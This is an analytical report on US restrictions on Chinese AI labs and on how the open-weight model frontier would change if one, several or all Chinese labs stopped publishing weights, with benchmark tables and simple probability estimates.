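The only federal order aimed at a particular lab's models covers DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to national security systems. The department issued it on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October.

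The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, although Xinhua described it as a ban on AI from "Chinese companies". An agency may still use Qwen or Kimi unless another rule forbids it.

Members of Congress want to extend the restrictions to more labs. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would ban federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would apply only to the Defense Department but names ten Chinese developers, seven of them on the roster. It also covers derivatives of banned models, including retrained, compressed or distilled versions.

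| Measure | Status | Labs on the roster it names | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | In force for Z.ai since January 2025 | Z.ai | American exports to the company |
| Pentagon list | Tencent added in January 2025 | Tencent | Defence contracts |
| Homeland Security order | Issued in July 2026 | DeepSeek | Use by civilian agencies |
| Defence bill, section 1651 | Proposed as of October | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi | Use by the Defense Department |
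| China FIREWALL Act | Proposed in October | None by name | Use by federal agencies |

The derivative clause could affect many American companies. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on an earlier Kimi model, so the Pentagon might have to stop using Composer 2 even though an American company makes it. Some software vendors would probably drop Chinese models altogether, since maintaining a separate version for the government costs money.

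In a report of 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees call for similar limits. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as replacements. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report names Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker as users of Chinese models and warns that removing the models later would take years.

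These measures would reduce American demand for Chinese models without reducing the number of labs that publish. A hospital in Brazil could still download Qwen. The labs would lose some revenue and prestige, though, and winning foreign customers is one of their main reasons for publishing weights.

### Files on Hugging Face

Most foreign users download Chinese weights from Hugging Face, an American company. If the US government ordered the company to remove a lab's models and the courts allowed it, users in every country would lose access to those files on the site.

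The legal basis for such an order is uncertain. Export controls mainly govern what leaves the United States, and the January 2025 rule that covered some closed models' weights never applied to published ones. The November chip rule has removed that control, according to Morrison Foerster. The president has emergency powers over dealings with foreign companies, but the law behind them exempts "informational materials". In 2020, federal courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. Hugging Face could argue that model weights are information, though a court might treat them as working software.

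Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. A law against Chinese weights would face its own free-speech challenge, because it would stop researchers from sharing files they can now study freely.

An order to American hosting companies would affect more people than removing the files, since most people who use the largest models do so through a hosting company. If Fireworks, Amazon and other American companies had to stop offering Chinese models, their customers would lose that access at once. The Commerce Department did something similar in 2024 with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, when it banned new sales and updates in the United States but did not penalise people who kept using the software. Hosts in other countries could still serve Chinese models.

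The US government could not recall copies people already have. Users could make a model harder to recognise by renaming, compressing or retraining it. They could also distribute it through file-sharing networks that no single company controls.

Mirrors in China make removal even less effective. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a site similar to Hugging Face, and Chinese labs commonly post their models on both. If Hugging Face deleted Kimi K3.1 Pro, a foreign user could download the same files from ModelScope, perhaps more slowly. The user could check that the files were unaltered by comparing their checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents) with those of a trusted copy. The compressed and retrained versions that outsiders have posted on Hugging Face would be harder to find, unless their makers moved them to ModelScope too.

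ModelScope, however, gives the Chinese government control over access, because Beijing could order Alibaba to block foreign downloads as easily as Washington could pressure Hugging Face. As long as both sites carry a model, neither government on its own can remove it from the internet. If American pressure drove the labs off Hugging Face, foreign users would depend on a Chinese site for each new release until someone copied it elsewhere.

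### Whether export controls slowed the labs or encouraged them

Those who think the controls have slowed Chinese AI can point to the large gap in computing power. Luong cites estimates that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers, although another forecast put total Chinese spending as high as $98 billion. Training the American model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Moonshot itself forecast that losing foreign chips would double the time between its releases, which is more direct evidence that access to chips matters.

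The early controls had serious gaps. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials underestimated how far Chinese companies could get with large numbers of weaker chips. Officials also relied too heavily on limiting how fast chips exchange data, a restriction manufacturers could get round. The controls therefore made training less efficient, but probably slowed the labs less than officials had intended.

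The argument that controls encouraged open models rests partly on *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often people copied language-model projects on the software site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The gap was widest around controls on computing power. Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computation after the controls of October 2022.

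These results fit the idea that restrictions made open models more attractive, but they don't prove it. The Chinese increase is one extra copy per project every seven weeks, and copying a project is different from a company publishing its best model. Jin and colleagues show that China had promoted open-source software since at least 2015, before any of these controls. Luong leaves open whether China chose its open approach or adopted it out of necessity.

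The labs' decisions suggest that the chip controls were at most one of several reasons for publishing weights. Moonshot and StepFun began publishing after DeepSeek's R1 succeeded, more than two years after the 2022 controls. ByteDance faces the same chip restrictions and keeps its main models closed. But a shortage of chips does give a lab one good reason to publish. If it can't serve all its potential foreign customers, American and European hosts can run the published model on their own chips, and the lab can win users it would otherwise have turned away.

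The controls could therefore have both slowed training and made publication more attractive. Their effect on training may have been hard to see because the labs could rent foreign chips and train their models on American models' answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared only about two months behind the closed labs, when both were apparently available. Moonshot now has less of each, so Kimi K4 will be a better test of what the controls can do.

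## What changes if one lab, several or all of them withhold

If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the best model anyone could download in early December 2026 would be about six months behind the closed labs instead of three. The gap would be about the same if the other eight Chinese labs had withheld their models too, because Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Ergo is roughly as good as the second-best Chinese model. But Ergo is Amazon's first release of this kind, and other models from outside China are well behind it on several hard tests.

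### Removing labs one at a time

If cᵢ is the score of lab i's best published model, the open frontier is

F = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

A lab's marginal effect is how far F falls when that lab is left out. It is zero for every lab except the leader, and zero for the leader too if another lab has an equally good model.

The first row of the table leaves out Moonshot, and each later row leaves out one more lab. The table covers only Chinese labs and uses the scores that Artificial Analysis gave their models in November.

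| Labs left out | Best remaining Chinese model | Progress Index (fall from 341) | Intelligence Index v5 (fall from 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Hy4 | 327 (14) | about 35 (11) |
| and Tencent | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 324 (17) | 33 (13) |
| and DeepSeek | GLM-5.3 | 323 (18) | 32 (14) |
| and Z.ai | Ling 3.1 Flash | 322 (19) | 30 (16) |
| and Ant Group | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 321 (20) | 30 (16) |
| and Xiaomi | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 320 (21) | – |
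| and Alibaba | Step 5 Preview and M3.1 Flash | 318 (23) | – |

Most of the fall comes from losing Moonshot. After that, leaving out one more lab never costs over three points.

By Raschka's dates, the closed labs took 84 days to gain 14 points over the summer, or six days a point. At that rate, leaving out the next six labs after Moonshot would add another 54 days of delay. But the closed labs have since sped up, gaining 31 points between 1 September and 3 December, or three days a point. At that pace, 14 points takes only about six weeks.

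The Intelligence Index changes its tests too often to convert points into days the same way, but Moonshot's own progress allows a rough estimate. The company gained at least 14 points in the 99 days between launching Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. At that pace, the 11-point gap between Moonshot and Tencent equals at most 78 days of progress, close to the 84 days from the other index.

MiniMax's M4 model matches Moonshot's Kimi on the Intelligence Index, and MiniMax has promised to publish its weights. Once it does, which could be soon, users would lose little if only one of the two labs had withheld its model. They would lose about 11 points on the index if both had, so adding up the labs' separate effects would miss that loss.

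### How much depends on the measure

The two indices agree on Moonshot's importance partly because both average over many kinds of work. For a single kind of work, the loss if Moonshot withholds its weights can range from none to very large.

If Moonshot had withheld its models in October, the best open-weight model would have been no worse at hacking, since Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first that month. The same may be true now, since DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat Moonshot's K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test.

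The opposite is true of research tasks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 36% and Ergo 21% (Amazon, 2026). Before Ergo came out, the next-best open model was DeepSeek's, at 13%. If Kimi had been withheld then, a research laboratory using it would have lost more than half of the tasks an open model could do.

The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. Raschka estimated that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed labs when Moonshot released it in July. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined four tests of AI agents and found that K3 might score higher than Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model. On that measure, K3 had no lag. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because labs can train for public tests like these.

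If only Alibaba withheld its weights, the open frontier would not change, but people who run models on a single graphics card would probably miss Alibaba's releases more than Moonshot's. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, one point below two flagships with more than 25 times as many parameters, according to Willison (2026). Google's Gemma 4 31B, an American model of about the same size, was nearly 15 points below the best open model in June.

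### Earlier pauses

Labs have withheld strong models before, and the table shows how quickly other models replaced them. Scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using Epoch AI's spring 2026 data. The last column is the replacement's score minus that of the model it replaced.

| Pause | Replacement | Delay | Difference in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, after updating R1 in May 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 58 days | +3.6 |
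| DeepSeek, after V3.2 in December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 57 days | +1.8 |
| Alibaba withholds Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | Alibaba's own Qwen3-235B | Already published | +0.9 |
| Alibaba withholds Qwen 3.6 Max, April 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | Same day | +1.4 |
| Meta withholds Muse Spark, April 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About two months | About +1 (estimate) |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so only the first of these differences is large enough to mean much. The delays are more informative.

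DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to V4, though it published R1 and several updates in between. From the R1 update in May 2025 to late April 2026, the open frontier rose by 9.4 ECI points. DeepSeek led again for eight weeks in that period with V3.2, but only by 0.65 points over Alibaba's model from July. If it had withheld V3.2, users would hardly have noticed the difference in capability. When V4 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis placed it just behind Moonshot's and Xiaomi's new models.

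This doesn't prove that DeepSeek was unimportant, since its rivals were still using its published methods.

Alibaba set the open frontier back even less by keeping its flagships closed, and gave up little itself. Qwen3-Max was no better than a model Alibaba had already published. Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba also sold only as a service, was 0.9 points ahead of the best open model when it came out on 31 March 2026, but Moonshot passed it 20 days later.

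Meta is the exception. Its Llama models led other open models until late 2024, but Meta lost that lead before it stopped publishing weights. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for that period, Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 in July 2024 and DeepSeek V3 scored 94 in December. Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, mainly for use in its own products (Fortune, 2026).

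Meta's closed Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, nearly seven points above Kimi K2.5, the best open model in the table at that date. Closed labs had reached Muse Spark's level two months earlier and Kimi K2.5's level eight months earlier, so Meta's decision to withhold the weights left open models about six months further behind than they could have been. Most of that extra lag was short-lived. Kimi K2.6 halved the gap in points twelve days later. By mid-June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index, and GPT-5.4 scores one point above Muse Spark on the ECI.

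Meta's decision stood out because its model was far ahead of other open models. Moonshot's 11-point lead puts it in a similar position now. Meta's case, with its two-month delay, is therefore a better guide than Alibaba's to the effect of Moonshot withholding its next flagship.

New leaders have appeared often enough to make delays of this length typical. yaroslavvb counted 23 record-setting releases up to mid-June 2026, or about one every two months. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models now catch up twice as fast with each generation of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and between 4.8 and 6 months to match the first strong agents. Lambert (2026) disagreed, writing in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* in February that the gap was holding steady at about six months. Three generations, each with its own set of tests, are too few to settle this.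 The labs that caught up also had access to foreign chips and to American models' answers, which are now harder to get.

### The chance that somebody publishes

Suppose Moonshot stops, and each of the eight other labs has a 30% chance of publishing a model as good as K3.1 Pro by the summer. This number is only an illustration. If the labs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

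1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

With seven labs, the chance that at least one publishes is about 92%, so losing one more lab makes little difference. If there is also a 20% chance that the government bans all of them from publishing, the overall chance falls from 94% to 0.8 × 94%, or about 75%. Adding more Chinese labs cannot raise it above 80%, because the ban would apply to them too.

| Assumptions | Chance that somebody publishes |
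|---|---|
| Eight labs, no ban | 94% |
| Seven labs, no ban | 92% |
| Eight labs, 20% chance of a ban | 75% |
| Unlimited labs, 20% chance of a ban | 80% |
| Eight labs, 15% chance of a ban | 80% |
| Eight labs, 20% chance of a ban, plus one lab abroad | 83% |

The last row adds a lab that a Chinese ban would not affect and gives it the same 30% chance. That lab helps more than any number of additional Chinese labs would. Cutting the chance of a ban from 20% to 15% would help as much as adding an unlimited number of Chinese labs.

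A ban is the extreme way for independence to fail. A shortage of chips or money would do something milder, making every lab less likely to succeed without stopping all of them. Suppose there is an even chance of good conditions, in which each lab has a 50% chance, and bad ones, in which each has a 10% chance. The average is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of the eight publishes is

1 − (0.5 × 0.5⁸ + 0.5 × 0.9⁸) ≈ 78%

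In this case, having more labs does help: with sixteen, the chance that at least one releases its weights would be about 91%, because some lab may still manage to release even in bad conditions. The new American limits on rented chips are closer to this case than to a ban because they affect the labs unequally. A private instruction from Beijing to withhold weights would work like a ban.

The labs' actual chances of a release also differ widely. MiniMax has already trained a model at this level and only needs to publish it, so its chance is far above 30%, while StepFun's is probably well below that. If most of the chance of a release comes from MiniMax, the 94% figure overstates how much protection the other seven labs provide.

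### What remains without any Chinese lab

Before December, the alternatives from outside China were weaker and changed quickly. At the start of June 2026, a user who refused Chinese models would have had to switch from Kimi K2.6, which scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, to Gemma 4 31B, which scored 39. Nvidia then released a model that scored 48, which cut the gap from 15 points to six, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then ten months old, scored 33.

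Meta returned to releasing open weights in October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, that can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Amazon released Ergo 47 days later. Raschka puts Ergo at 323 on the Progress Index, 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's Hy4 was also 14 points below Kimi in November, so Ergo and Hy4 are probably about level.

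Amazon's announcement compares several of these models with two Chinese ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. The table gives the higher of the two Chinese scores on each test. The last column shows how far the best score would fall without those two models.

| Test | Best Chinese | Ergo | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 | Muse Spark Open | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 59.1 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
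| FrontierSWE v2 (software) | 30.2 | 31.5 | 25.9 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 51.3 | 39.4 | 28.1 | 0 |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 49.7 | 3.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 12.9 | 30.1 | 5.1 | 17.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 14.4 |

Without Chinese models, a company could still get routine software written today, but it would lose a good deal if it needed an agent to work through long technical jobs on its own. Amazon ran many of these tests itself and designed the private ones around its own business, so Ergo's first place there may not carry over to other companies. The AutomationBench scores, which come from an independent leaderboard, also put Ergo just behind Kimi.

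The alternatives from outside China depend on Amazon almost as heavily as the Chinese field depends on Moonshot. Without Amazon's Ergo, the best score from outside China would drop from 46 to 30 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 21 to 3 on the research tasks. Amazon has no record of publishing successive flagships. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon tuned the model for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily customers could run it elsewhere at first.

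Substitutes also become outdated without new releases. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the best American open model in June, solved under 4% of the tasks in DeepSWE and none in Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Amazon's tests. The low scores may partly reflect a poor fit between the model and the test software, but the model has clearly fallen behind.

If American companies withheld their models as well, the best remaining model in Amazon's comparison would be Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. It scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.8, an older closed model, on DeepSWE and on Amazon's private software tasks. There are also public projects, such as a Swiss consortium that Mozilla describes, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Such a project is far from the frontier, but others can build on its complete training recipe.

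### Whether the alternatives rely on Chinese models

The leading alternatives don't appear to start from Chinese weights. Slashdot describes Ergo as internally developed, and Muse Spark Open comes from a line of models that Meta built for its own apps. Mistral and Nvidia have trained their own base models for years. Thinking Machines is harder to judge, but its smaller Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times. This design is unusual enough that the company is probably training its own models.

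Other ties are less direct. Nvidia used answers from DeepSeek and Qwen models in training data that it published for earlier Nemotron models. American researchers also use Chinese training methods such as GRPO, and Lambert calls Qwen the default model for language-model research, as Llama once was. If Chinese labs stopped their open releases, these models would still work, but their successors would lose a source of new methods and training data.

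The alternatives also come with conditions. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, notes that large hosting services need a separate agreement with Meta to offer Muse Spark Open, subject to a $20 million threshold like the one in Kimi K3's licence. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss have the more permissive Apache licence but are much weaker.

### What a stop would look like to users

If labs stopped releasing weights, users would keep the models they have, so the open frontier would stay at its current level rather than fall. The falls in the tables above measure what users would be missing if those models had never been released.

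If every Chinese lab had stopped releasing open weights on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available, with its 337 points, but Ergo would be the best open model still likely to get a successor. Ergo was 177 days behind the closed labs. If American open-weight labs stayed that far behind, they would reach 337 points around 25 February 2027. The best open model would therefore not improve for about twelve weeks, and after that it would be six months behind the closed labs instead of three.

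If American labs stopped too, Kimi would be about 15 months behind a year later.

A cloud company or a government with enough chips could slow that decline by training K3.1 Pro further, as Moonshot did with K3. But outsiders would lack Moonshot's training data and experience, and few could afford to do the work and then give the result away.

Withholding would also affect existing users at different times. Lambert observes that many companies set up an open model once and never replace it if it performs well enough. These companies would lose nothing for months. Companies that compete on having the latest model, such as makers of coding tools, would suffer first.

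### Imitation or replacement

So far, when a lab has withheld its weights, rivals have more often taken its place than followed its example. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 twelve days after Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, and the same day Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Max only as a closed model. ByteDance has always kept its main models closed, and none of the nine labs on the roster has followed it completely.

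Meta's return to open weights shows the same pressure on a US lab. In August, Mark Zuckerberg presented open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune, 2026). But *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed.

This makes the American alternatives less independent of China than one would expect of labs under a different government. If the Chinese labs stopped releasing weights, Meta would lose one of its stated reasons for publishing its own. It might publish anyway to win their former users, or it might decide that it no longer needed to.

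Any Chinese lab whose rivals closed would face the same choice. A lab can charge a high price for a closed model only for what it does better than the free ones. If Moonshot closed its next flagship while MiniMax published an equal one, many customers would take MiniMax's. If MiniMax had already closed, Moonshot could charge for its whole lead over the remaining open models. Each lab that stops publishing models near the top therefore makes closing more profitable for the others. While several labs are close together, another will probably replace one that closes. With only one or two left at the top, one lab's closing could well lead another to close.

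Labs do copy milder restrictions. Lambert also found a $20 million threshold in MiniMax M3's licence, though the exact terms differ, and both Moonshot and Z.ai have adopted staged release. A lab loses few users by adding restrictions like these, so it can adopt them without waiting for its rivals.

Withholding a model for safety has so far delayed wider access to its capabilities. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring because the model could build sophisticated software exploits on its own. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, wrote that similarly capable models had arrived, and gave Z.ai's open-weight model as the example. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI separately estimated a similar lag of six to seven months. Anthropic's partners used the delay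 to find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities.

Z.ai could have gained much less time by withholding GLM-5.3 for good, because within ten weeks of its release DeepSeek and Moonshot had both published models that did far better than Kimi K3 on Moonshot's hacking test. One lab's restraint would gain more time than that only if the others shared its reason for holding back. They might if a model caused a serious attack, because each lab would then fear being blamed for the next attack.
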